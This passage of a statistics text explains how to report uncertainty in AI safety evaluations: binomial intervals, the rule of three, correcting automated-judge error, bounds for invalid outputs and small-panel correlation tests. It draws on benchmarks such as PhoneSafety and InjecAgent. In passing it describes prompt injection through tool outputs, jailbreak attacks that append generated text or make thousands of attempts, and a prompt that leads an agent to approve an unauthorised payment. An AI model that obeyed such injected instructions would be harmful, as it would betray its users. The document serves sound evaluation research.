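upper end = 97.5% point of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

If x is 0, the lower end is 0. If x is n, the upper end is 1.

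For the *Bayesian interval*, Bowyer and colleagues first assume that all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. After x unsafe actions in n cases, the updated distribution is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1), and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. Given this assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the interval, which is not guaranteed for the other intervals.

Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely on three of PhoneSafety's 77 deceptive screens, or 3.9%. The four methods give these 95% intervals.

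| Method | Lower end (%) | Upper end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (CLT) | −0.4 | 8.2 |
| Wilson | 1.3 | 10.8 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.8 | 11.0 |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 1.4 | 10.8 |

The standard interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper end is more than two points below the others, so an evaluator who used it would understate how unsafe the agent might be. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for independent cases, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. Fan and colleagues use Wilson intervals for their robot safety rates, which come from 200 episodes per model in each set of tabletop tasks.

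The choice of method matters little for large test sets. For Gemini's overall rate of 62.0%, switching to the Wilson interval moves each end by less than 0.1 points. In Kotawala's simulations of paired comparisons with 500 cases, all five tests, including McNemar's, had false-positive rates within 1.1 points of the intended 5%. This also supports the "few hundred" in Bowyer and colleagues' advice.

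Bowyer and colleagues also found poor coverage for bootstrap intervals, which use random resamples of the cases. For small sets of clustered questions, even Miller's clustered standard errors gave coverage that was too low, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters achieved the right coverage. This comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian methods, because the simulations drew the true rates from the same distribution that those methods assume. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but they generally contained the true rate at least as often as the standard intervals did.

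Arawjo tested these recommendations on simulated results and on small samples from real benchmarks. For a single yes-or-no rate, Arawjo supports the Wilson interval, and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 cases. For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but Arawjo found that an older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage, controlled false positives better and ran much faster. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 cases. The Bonett–Price formula adds one to each of b and c and two to n, then calculates an interval much like the standard one.

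Both studies reject the standard interval for small test sets but disagree on what should replace it. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

### Zero failures and the rule of three

A record of no unsafe actions still allows for a substantial unsafe rate. If an agent acts unsafely with probability p on each of n independent cases, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

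(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. This is the *rule of three*.

In PhoneSafety, Tang and colleagues selected 102 cases in which the safe and unsafe actions are both taps on clearly separate parts of the screen. AutoGLM 9B took no unsafe action in any of them. The rule of three (3/102) and the exact formula both give an upper bound of 2.9%. The upper ends of the two-sided intervals are slightly higher, at 3.5% to 3.6%, because these intervals allow only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.

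If the 102 cases were representative of an agent's use, a rate of 2.9% would mean about 29,000 unsafe actions in a million uses. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test doesn't rule out 29,000. An agent with an unsafe rate of 0.68% would have an even chance of passing all 102 cases, yet it would take about 6,800 unsafe actions in a million uses. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would require about three million independent cases without a failure.

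Clustering raises the bound. With a design effect of 2.2, 102 cases carry about as much information as 46 independent ones, which puts the bound at about 6%. When there are no failures, every outcome is the same, so the evaluator can't estimate the strength of the clustering from these results and has to assume a value or estimate it from other data.

AutoGLM's record is even weaker evidence of safety than the 2.9% bound suggests, because the agent took no useful action in any of the 102 cases. It made neither safe nor unsafe choices, so its conditional safety, the safe share of its relevant actions, is 0/0, which is undefined. The bound applies only to AutoGLM as tested. If an update taught it to tap the right part of the screen, we couldn't use these results to predict which button it would choose.

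The subset is also unrepresentative of PhoneSafety. In the main analysis, AutoGLM acted unsafely in 65 cases (9.5%), a rate more than three times the bound. All but one of these unsafe actions were responses to harmful instructions, where the safe action is normally to stop. Tang and colleagues' selection rule excludes such cases because stopping isn't a tap.

### Estimating rare failures from limited tests

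Direct testing takes many runs when failures are rare. An evaluator who wants to see about ten failures at a rate of one in 100,000 needs around a million runs. Several groups looked for methods that need fewer runs in 2025 and 2026, but their methods estimate different quantities.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of a harmful reply to a given query. Its experiments show that a single run can be misleading, because significantly more queries produced at least one harmful reply when the model was sampled repeatedly at temperature 1.0. If a query has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful reply, the model will almost certainly pass a single test on it, but a million uses of that query would produce about 100 harmful replies.

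Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each query's probability of producing a given behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probability in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, because a larger sample of varied queries is more likely to include an unusually risky one. They found this rise predictable enough to forecast risks at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. These forecasts depend on the pattern continuing at larger scales and on the tested queries resembling later ones.

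Other researchers adapt engineering methods that divide a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If one in ten prompts reaches a first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on through five levels, the overall probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The evaluator can estimate each step's probability from a modest number of runs by concentrating on prompts that have already reached the previous level.

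*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of step-by-step simulation without access to a model's internals. It tests ten models with downloadable weights and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It estimates the probability of severe cases of excessive resource use with as few as 200 evaluations.

With 200 ordinary tests and no failures, the rule of three could only put the upper bound at 1.5%. The improvement comes from measuring how severe each response is, which lets the evaluator learn from responses that fall short of the worst outcome. A scorer that records only "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't provide this information. Eshra and colleagues use another language model to define a reproducible distribution of prompts, and their probabilities refer to that distribution. Developers can use it to compare models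 on equal terms, but it may not match what users type.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a method that searches among a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and so requires access to the model's internals. The paper also distinguishes finding a failure from estimating how often failures occur. Testers who find a prompt that makes an agent approve an unauthorised payment have proved that such a prompt exists. To estimate how often one would come up in ordinary use, they would also need to know how much more likely their search was to produce it than ordinary use is.

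## Scoring and prompt choices that error bars leave out

Standard errors for repeated runs and for new cases leave out uncertainty from the choice of prompt, the scoring rule and the labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that when an AI model acts as the judge, Miller's error bars assume its labels are correct. If another reasonable scoring rule would move a rate by 20 points, an interval of ±3.6 points shows only a small part of the uncertainty.

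Both sides of the dispute over error bars can cite the errors that a sampling interval leaves out. Opponents say the interval gives false precision when those errors are larger than the sampling error. Tang and colleagues omit error bars and base their conclusions partly on checks that vary the prompt and the reference answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, want developers to report uncertainty and also show how the score changes with other scorers.

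### PhoneSafety with another prompt and other reference answers

Tang and colleagues tested two protocols, or sets of rules for the agent, on 200 PhoneSafety cases. Under the strict protocol, the agent should ask the user whenever an action might need further authorisation. Under the minimal one, it can go ahead if the user's instruction already authorises the action. The team first relabelled the actions recorded under the strict prompt, using the minimal rules, and then reran the agents with the minimal prompt.

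| Model | Nothing useful, strict (%) | Nothing useful, minimal rerun (%) | Safe, strict (%) | Safe, same actions relabelled (%) | Safe, minimal rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0 | 46.5 | 62.5 | 36.0 | 38.5 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 29.5 | 34.5 | 56.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.0 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 30.0 | 27.0 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 41.5 | 56.0 | 33.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.7 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 30.7 | 40.0 |

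Relabelling lowered Gemini's safe rate by 26.5 points, although Gemini's behaviour did not change. Both figures are valid because the two protocols define "safe" differently.

The rerun changed the agents' behaviour as well. Gemini's rate of doing nothing useful rose from 30.0% to 46.5%, above the original 95% interval's upper limit of 36.4%. The rises for Gemini, Claude and Kimi are 2.7 to 3.4 standard errors, even if we treat the two runs as independent samples. Seed's rise and GPT-5.5's fall are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 also moved from fourth to first on safe actions.

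Scores also depend on the reference answers. If the reference safe action is a tap on a particular button and the agent asks the user instead, the software classifies the output as "nothing useful". Tang and colleagues found 98 such requests among the 2,390 outputs in that category. Counting all of them as safe raised Seed's safe rate by 4.8 points and Gemini's by 2.9, and left GELab-Zero's unchanged. The ranking stayed the same, but Gemini's lead over Seed shrank from 19 cases to six.

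Claude's third place on the ordinary phone tasks may depend on a scoring decision. The software accepts a tap within a fixed distance of the target, but Tang and colleagues widened that distance for Claude because its taps were consistently offset. Claude led MobileAgent 3.5 by only about 14 steps in 7,168. A wider limit can't lower a score, so Claude might have come fourth or lower under the common limit.

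### Bounds for invalid and missing outputs

The InjecAgent benchmark tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data its tools return. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) reran 300 InjecAgent items on 22 models. Their main score is the percentage of valid outputs in which the agent resisted the attack, so malformed outputs are excluded.

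An evaluator can find out how much this matters without knowing why the outputs were invalid. Suppose the agent resisted in s of v valid outputs, out of N items in total. Counting every invalid output as a successful attack gives the lowest possible rate, and counting every one as resisted gives the highest:

s/N ≤ rate ≤ (s + N − v)/N

Llama-3.1-8B gave only 116 valid outputs out of 300 and resisted in 37 of them, a rate of 31.9%. Counting the other 184 outputs as non-resistance would lower the rate to 12.3% (37/300), and counting them as resistance would raise it to 73.7% (221/300).

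| Model | Valid outputs (of 300) | Resisted, valid outputs only (%) | Lower bound (%) | Upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 300 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 238 | 76.9 | 61.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 297 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 | 31.9 | 12.3 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 253 | 31.2 | 26.3 | 42.0 |

The distance between the bounds equals the share of invalid outputs, which is 61 points for Llama-3.1-8B. A sampling interval around its 31.9% runs only from about 23% to 40%. More items would narrow the sampling interval but wouldn't bring the bounds closer together if the model kept producing invalid outputs at the same rate.

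The two Llama models look equally resistant to attacks when only valid outputs are scored. Llama-3.1-8B is far ahead if invalid outputs count as resisted attacks, but far behind if they count as successful ones. o3-mini beats Gemini 2.5 Flash however invalid outputs are scored, so wide uncertainty about some models doesn't prevent firm comparisons between others.

For a claim about new items, an evaluator can combine the bounds with sampling error by subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the lower bound and adding 1.96 standard errors to the upper bound. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a range of 8.6% to 78.7%, and nearly all of that width comes from invalid outputs.

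The score on valid outputs could fairly stand in for the missing results if validity were unrelated to resistance. That is doubtful here, because Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to give more valid outputs. Counting invalid outputs as resisted may suit someone who only wants to know whether this agent, as built, would carry out the attack, but it treats incompetence as resistance, which PhoneSafety's third category was designed to expose.

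Other results are missing because something went wrong in the evaluation. Command-R had no usable result on a different benchmark, and the records don't show whether the model or the service that routed the requests was at fault. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated one of their correlations using every possible score for Command-R and another missing model.

Scores also depend on how researchers count responses that the judge fails to label. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, the judge returned an empty label for 5% of 6,920 responses. The researchers counted these as "false", the label for responses that don't match the expected unsafe answer. The overall match rate could therefore be up to five percentage points higher than reported.

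### Errors in automated judges

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,040 replies to eight automated evaluators. The replies came from two Llama models under an attack that adds machine-generated text to harmful requests. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand and judged 48 of the attacks successful. Four of the evaluators gave these results:

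| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama-2 (%) | Success rate, Llama-3 (%) | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2 | 5.0 | – | – |
| AI judge with written criteria | 4.4 | 4.6 | 9 | 8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5 | 7.7 | 35 | 45 |

Llama-3 is the more robust of the two models when the HarmBench classifier scores the replies, but the less robust when OpenAI Moderation does. The human labels show little difference. The gap under OpenAI Moderation came from false alarms, even though it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the annotator didn't, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

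The cutoff for turning a judge's scores into yes-or-no labels can matter as much as the choice of judge. Using one judge's scores from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or higher and 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

Judge error can also distort a comparison between two conditions. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that store information from past tasks, includes human checks of 855 pairs of responses, each with one response produced with memory and one without. Memory raised the unsafe rate from 13.3% to 33.6% according to the judge's labels, but from 9.7% to 20.7% according to the human labels. The increase was nearly twice as large under the judge's labels because the judge wrongly marked as unsafe 16.5% of the safe responses with memory, but only 4.5% of those without it.

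Overall agreement with human labels is a poor guide to whether a judge labels risky outputs correctly. In a small pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a judge agreed with the author's safety-risk labels on 72.2% of 54 outputs but matched none of the 11 labels that marked a risk. A judge that always answered "no risk" would have agreed on 79.6%.

### Correcting a rate for judge error

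The correction uses two properties of the judge. *Sensitivity*, q₁, is the probability that it flags a response that is truly unsafe, and *specificity*, q₀, is the probability that it passes one that is truly safe. If θ is the true unsafe rate, the judge flags a share

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term covers correct flags and the second false alarms. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which medical researchers have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

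θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose an evaluator uses the judge from the memory study on 2,000 new responses and it flags 640 (32.0%) as unsafe. In the human checks of responses with memory, it flagged 175 of 177 unsafe responses and passed 566 of 678 safe ones, so q₁ is 0.989 and q₀ is 0.835. The corrected rate is (0.320 + 0.835 − 1)/(0.835 + 0.989 − 1), or 18.8%.

A judge can overstate or understate the unsafe rate. Lee and colleagues show that the flagged share is too high when the true unsafe rate θ is below (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁) and too low when θ is above it. This threshold is 94% for the memory study's judge, so that judge will nearly always overstate the rate. For the HarmBench classifier in Wan and colleagues' data, the threshold is 1.4%, so the classifier understates any true rate above that.

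The estimates of q₀ and q₁ have sampling error of their own. With n judged responses, and m₁ unsafe and m₀ safe ones in the human-labelled set, the approximate variance is

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

In the example, the standard error is 1.9 points and the corrected 95% interval runs from 15.1% to 22.5%. The uncorrected interval, 30.0% to 34.0%, is narrower and lies entirely above it. Lee and colleagues also add a small-sample adjustment, which makes little difference here. In their simulations, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected one contained it about 95% of the time.

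The count of flagged responses is exact, but because the judge makes mistakes, the number of truly unsafe ones is an estimate. It therefore needs an error bar even when the claim covers only the recorded responses. For that claim, p(1 − p) in the formula becomes θq₁(1 − q₁) + (1 − θ)q₀(1 − q₀), the part of the variance that the judge's mistakes cause. The standard error falls only from 1.9 to 1.7 points. PhoneSafety's scoring software might need a similar correction, but the published agreement figures compare two human experts with each other, so they don't provide the software's error rates.

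The correction magnifies sampling error when the judge is weak. In Wan and colleagues' data, OpenAI Moderation had a sensitivity of 27% and a specificity of 95%, so the correction divides by 0.23, which multiplies the error in the flagged share by more than four. If q₀ + q₁ equals 1, the judge flags safe and unsafe responses equally often and its labels contain no information about θ.

*Prediction-powered inference* instead subtracts the judge's average error in the human-labelled set. In the memory study, the judge flagged 33.6% of the responses with memory and the annotator counted 20.7% as unsafe, a difference of 12.9 points. Subtracting this from the judge's 32.0% rate on the new responses gives an estimate of 19.1%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this method has a smaller variance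 than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues reply that it becomes biased when the labelled set and the test set have different shares of unsafe responses, which the Rogan–Gladen correction can handle. The disagreement largely disappears if the evaluator hand-labels a random sample of the outputs she is scoring.

She may then not need the judge. If the 855 human labels came from such a sample, they would give a standard error of 1.4 points on their own, smaller than with either correction in this example. Chen and colleagues describe a tuned version of prediction-powered inference that gives a noisy judge less weight. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, and found none accurate enough for their correction to beat using the same number of human labels directly.

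### When a judge's error rates don't carry over

Any correction that uses error rates from another data set assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both. In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 successful attacks on Llama-2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama-3, mainly because it missed replies to requests for misinformation. The classifier put the attack success rate for Llama-3 at 1.9%, while the annotator's figure was 5.0%. Correcting the classifier's estimate with its error rates on Llama-2 would have lowered it to 0.9%, making it less accurate.

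A judge's error rates can also change with the style and subject of the outputs it scores. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of the outputs raised a judge's rate of missed harmful replies by up to 24 points on the same data set. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are better at spotting explicit content such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

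Attacks that try many prompts give a judge many chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 safe replies as harmful, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate by the judge's labels. After the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful, it ranked lowest.

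The same study reports that safety judges do little better than chance when checked against 6,642 human labels. But people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which excluded the obvious refusals. The result therefore applies to contested replies and probably understates accuracy on a whole benchmark. The precision correction also can't add back harmful replies that the flagging judge missed, because people never labelled them.

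### Intervals, tables and statements

A confidence interval can account for a source of error if the evaluator has a sample from which to estimate its size. For judge error, this is a random sample of outputs that people have labelled. For prompt wording, it could be a random set of paraphrases of the same instruction, each of which the evaluator has run. Invalid outputs can be included without such a sample, but the evaluator should label the resulting range as worst-case bounds, because the 95% confidence level covers only sampling error.

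When scorers define "unsafe" differently, their results belong in a table, with each scorer listed separately. Khan and Hadfield-Menell scored the same replies from 13 models with the scorers of five safety benchmarks. For one set of prompts, the average unsafe rate was 97% under the benchmark's own scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, and 12% under a scorer that requires specific harmful details. The average of those two rates wouldn't match any existing definition, and the five scorers aren't a random sample of possible scorers. A table also shows which conclusions hold across definitions. Gemma 2 was among the three safest models in every ranked combination of prompts and scorers, while the rank of a model tuned for finance ranged across nine places.

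PhoneSafety's published checks are enough for a table of this kind on Gemini's lead over Seed.

| Scoring or prompt choice | Cases | Gemini safe (%) | Seed safe (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 684 | 62.0 | 59.2 | 2.8 |
| Requests to the user also count as safe | 684 | 64.9 | 64.0 | 0.9 |
| All cases, including 16 with incomplete references | 700 | 60.6 | 57.9 | 2.7 |
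| Without 32 cases whose tap targets overlap | 652 | 63.5 | 60.9 | 2.6 |
| Strict prompt, subset | 200 | 62.5 | 56.0 | 6.5 |
| Minimal prompt and labels, subset | 200 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 8.0 |

Gemini leads in every row, so these choices don't explain its lead. But the rows share most of their cases, so their agreement isn't evidence that the lead would hold on new cases. The paired test is still needed to assess that.

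Some errors can't be estimated from a sample or checked against a list of alternatives, so the evaluator can only disclose them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their 98 requests to the user are one identifiable kind of acceptable answer and that others may exist. Wan and colleagues relied on a single annotator, so they treat the labels as one explicit reference rather than the truth. A disclosure is more useful if it gives the likely direction of the error. For example, *Remembering More, Risking More* calls its reported rates upper bounds because the judge's mistakes were overwhelmingly false alarms.

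## What a correlation test can show with a handful of models

A claim about a pattern across models depends on how many models the researchers compared, as well as how many cases they ran. Across eight models, Tang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.239 between agents' success on ordinary phone tasks and their conditional safety, the safe share of their relevant actions. This supports their heading "General Capability Does Not Predict Safe Choices". Success on ordinary tasks had a much higher correlation, 0.906, with the rate of taking any relevant action at all, which supports their view that doing nothing useful is a sign of low capability.

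### Three ways to report a coefficient

A researcher can present the coefficient only as a description of the panel, as Tang and colleagues do in their appendix. Hirschauer and colleagues defend this approach with the example of a study that relates average education to birth rates in every member state of the United Nations. Because the study covers every country, they would report the coefficient without a p-value.

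A researcher can add a permutation test, which shows how unusual the correlation coefficient is among all the ways of pairing the same scores. The test doesn't require the models to be a sample from a larger population, but the researcher does need to justify why the reshuffled pairings are a sensible comparison.

Another option is to treat the models as a random sample from a larger population and report a confidence interval for the correlation in that population. Only this option yields an estimate for models that weren't tested, and it requires the strongest assumptions.

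### The permutation distribution for four models

Suppose a study ranks four models by capability and by safety, with no ties. If the models are listed by capability rank, from 1 to 4, their safety ranks can come in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. For four models, Spearman's formula is ρ = 1 − Σd²/10, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The order 1243, for example, has differences of 0, 0, −1 and 1, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

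The two-sided p-value is the share of the 24 orders whose ρ is at least as far from zero as the observed ρ.

| Σd² | ρ | Orders of the safety ranks | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1234 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1243, 1324, 2134 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2143 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 1342, 1423, 2314, 3124 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1432, 3214 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0 | 2413, 3142 | 1 |
| 12 | −0.2 | 2341, 4123 | 0.92 |
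| 14 | −0.4 | 2431, 3241, 4132, 4213 | 0.75 |
| 16 | −0.6 | 3412 | 0.42 |
| 18 | −0.8 | 3421, 4231, 4312 | 0.33 |
| 20 | −1.0 | 4321 | 0.083 |

With four models, a two-sided test can't give a significant result at the 5% level, because even a perfect match between the two rankings has a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. A one-sided test can, since the p-value for a perfect match is then 1/24, or 0.042, but only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the scores.

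The same counting works for larger panels. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of orders.

| Models | Number of orders | Smallest possible two-sided p-value | Weakest ρ, of either sign, that is significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 | none |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | none |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 | 0.886 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.0004 | 0.786 |
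| 8 | 40,320 | under 0.0001 | 0.738 |
| 9 | 362,880 | under 0.0001 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | under 0.0001 | 0.648 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | under 0.0001 | 0.447 |

With five models, only a perfect rank correlation is significant. The five invented models in the first section had a ρ of 0.8, but 16 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, so the p-value is 0.13.

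### What the p-value means when nobody sampled the models

The textbook interpretation of a p-value assumes that a chance mechanism, such as a random draw, produced the data. This is rarely true of panels of models. In *A Nonstochastic Interpretation of Reported Significance Levels*, Freedman and Lane (1983) proposed a way to interpret p-values when there was no such mechanism.

The technical-report version, Freedman and Lane's *Significance Testing in a Nonstochastic Setting*, illustrates the idea with 584 applicants to one of the largest graduate departments at Berkeley. The department accepted 28% of the men and 24% of the women, and the standard test gives a p-value of 0.26. The applicants weren't a random sample, and the test doesn't model how the department made its decisions. But an investigator could split the same applicants by handedness, by the first letter of their surname or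 arbitrarily, and about a quarter of all possible splits would produce a bigger gap than the split by sex. Most of those splits have nothing to do with admissions, so the four-point gap isn't remarkable.

In a second example, which involves a correlation, Freedman and Lane ask whether the number of bathrooms helps predict the prices of 28 houses in Erie, Pennsylvania, once taxes and living space are known. They predict the prices without using bathrooms, then shuffle the prediction errors among the houses. In about 10% of the shuffles, bathrooms appear to matter more than in the real data.

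On this reading, the p-value is "simply a descriptive statistic" that gives the position of the real pairing among the artificial ones. If a panel has a p-value of 0.02, then 2% of the ways of assigning the same safety scores to the same models would give a correlation at least as strong. That is a reason to look for an explanation, but not a basis for inferring anything about a ninth model. *Statistics without probability* (Vokey, 1998) similarly treats significance as a matter of how typical a result is, without reference to a population.

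Freedman and Lane require the transformed data to be comparable to the original apart from the feature in question. Splits of applicants by surname clearly meet this condition. It is more doubtful that reshuffled safety scores do when several models come from the same family, because a random shuffle separates related models whose scores would naturally be close.

Their reading also helps interpret studies that mix the approaches. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines the code of 31 safety benchmarks and describes them as a census, "not a sample drawn from a larger population", yet reports p-values and 95% confidence intervals. The p-values can be descriptive in Freedman and Lane's sense, but the intervals can't, because a census leaves no other benchmarks from the same period to generalise to.

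### Fisher's interval

Suppose the researcher is willing to treat her models as a sample. The chance error in r is lopsided when the true correlation is far from zero, because r can't go above 1 or below −1. Ronald Fisher's solution was to convert r to a scale on which the error is roughly symmetrical, add the margin there, and convert back:

z = ½ ln( (1 + r)/(1 − r) )

limits on the z scale: z ± 1.96/√(n − 3)

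r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1)

The standard error on the z scale is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, not test cases. It is 0.45 for eight models, 0.24 for 20, and undefined for three.

Fisher's interval assumes that the models are independent draws from a population in which the two scores follow a *bivariate normal* distribution, a two-dimensional bell curve. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000) reviews work showing that departures from this distribution matter little when the two scores are unrelated, but that extreme values can seriously distort the interval when the scores are related. The paper also cites a 1938 recommendation to use the interval for Pearson's r only with 25 or more observations. Most safety panels are far smaller, so the interval is a rough guide for them even if their models are a random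 sample.

For Spearman's ρ, Bonett and Wright replace the standard error with √( (1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3) ), which is slightly larger. This version allows for normally distributed scores that have been transformed in any way that preserves their order. They tested it in simulations with 20 or more observations.

They also calculate how many observations are needed for a 95% interval with a total width of 0.3, such as one from about 0.33 to 0.63 around a correlation of 0.5.

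| Coefficient | Needed for Pearson | Needed for Spearman | Needed for Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 143 | 149 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 111 | 46 |
| 0.7 | 49 | 60 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 16 | 8 |

Kendall's τ is on a different scale from Pearson's correlation, so the rows don't compare relationships of equal strength. In a bivariate normal population, a τ of 0.5 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.71, which may be why τ seems to need fewer models.

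### The chance of detecting a real correlation

The *power* of a test is its chance of giving a significant result when there is a real effect of a stated size. Fisher's approximation gives these figures for a panel of eight models and a two-sided test at the 5% level. The last column uses a rule of thumb that 8/r² observations give at least 80% power for a Pearson correlation. The rule comes from *Table of sample sizes required* by MRC CBU, a psychology research unit in Cambridge.

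| True correlation | Power with eight models | Models needed by the 8/r² rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11% | 89 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 32 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 17 |
| 0.85 | 80% | 12 |

A study of eight models will miss a true correlation of 0.5 more than three times out of four. When the result is significant, it will overstate the correlation, because the estimated ρ must be at least 0.738 to reach significance. Amrhein, Trafimow and Greenland (2018), in *Inferential Statistics as Descriptive Statistics*, give selecting results by a significance threshold as one reason that statistical inferences often fail to replicate.

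### A recalculation of PhoneSafety's correlations

Tang and colleagues publish both scores for every model, so anyone can check their correlations and apply the other two approaches. All the figures below except their own 0.239 and 0.906 are recalculated from the published rates. The first two columns of figures show each model's difference from the panel average, which is 49.9% for ordinary tasks and 58.9% for conditional safety. Kimi 2.5 and MAI-UI 8B tie on ordinary tasks, so each has rank 5.5.

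| Model | Ordinary tasks, from average | Conditional safety, from average | Product | Task rank | Safety rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.0 | +26.8 | +348 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +8.8 | +21.8 | +192 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3.1 | +29.1 | +90 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | +2.9 | −27.5 | −79 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Kimi 2.5 | −1.2 | +1.4 | −2 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
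| MAI-UI 8B | −1.2 | −21.0 | +26 | 5.5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | −2.0 | −38.7 | +78 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoGLM 9B | −23.2 | +7.8 | −182 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

The products of the deviations add up to 471, and the squared deviations to 810 and 4,798. Pearson's r is therefore 471/√(810 × 4,798), or 0.239, as Tang and colleagues report. On the z scale this is 0.244, with a margin of ±1.96/√5, or ±0.877. Converting back gives a 95% interval of −0.56 to 0.81. If the eight models were a random sample, the data would be compatible with a fairly strong negative relation, no relation, or a very strong positive one.

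Spearman's ρ is much higher, at 0.61. It isn't significant (permutation p ≈ 0.12), but few people would call it weak.

The two coefficients differ mainly because of AutoGLM. It scored 26.7% on ordinary tasks, 21 points below the next model, and accounts for two-thirds of the squared deviations in those scores. It also had above-average conditional safety, so it contributes −182 to the sum of products. Leaving out AutoGLM gives a Pearson correlation of 0.71, while leaving out any other single model gives one between 0.05 and 0.32.

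| Ordinary tasks compared with | Models | Pearson (95% interval) | Spearman | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional safety | All eight | 0.24 (−0.56 to 0.81) | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Taking any relevant action | All eight | 0.91 (0.56 to 0.98) | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Conditional safety | Without AutoGLM | 0.71 (−0.09 to 0.95) | 0.77 | 0.053 |
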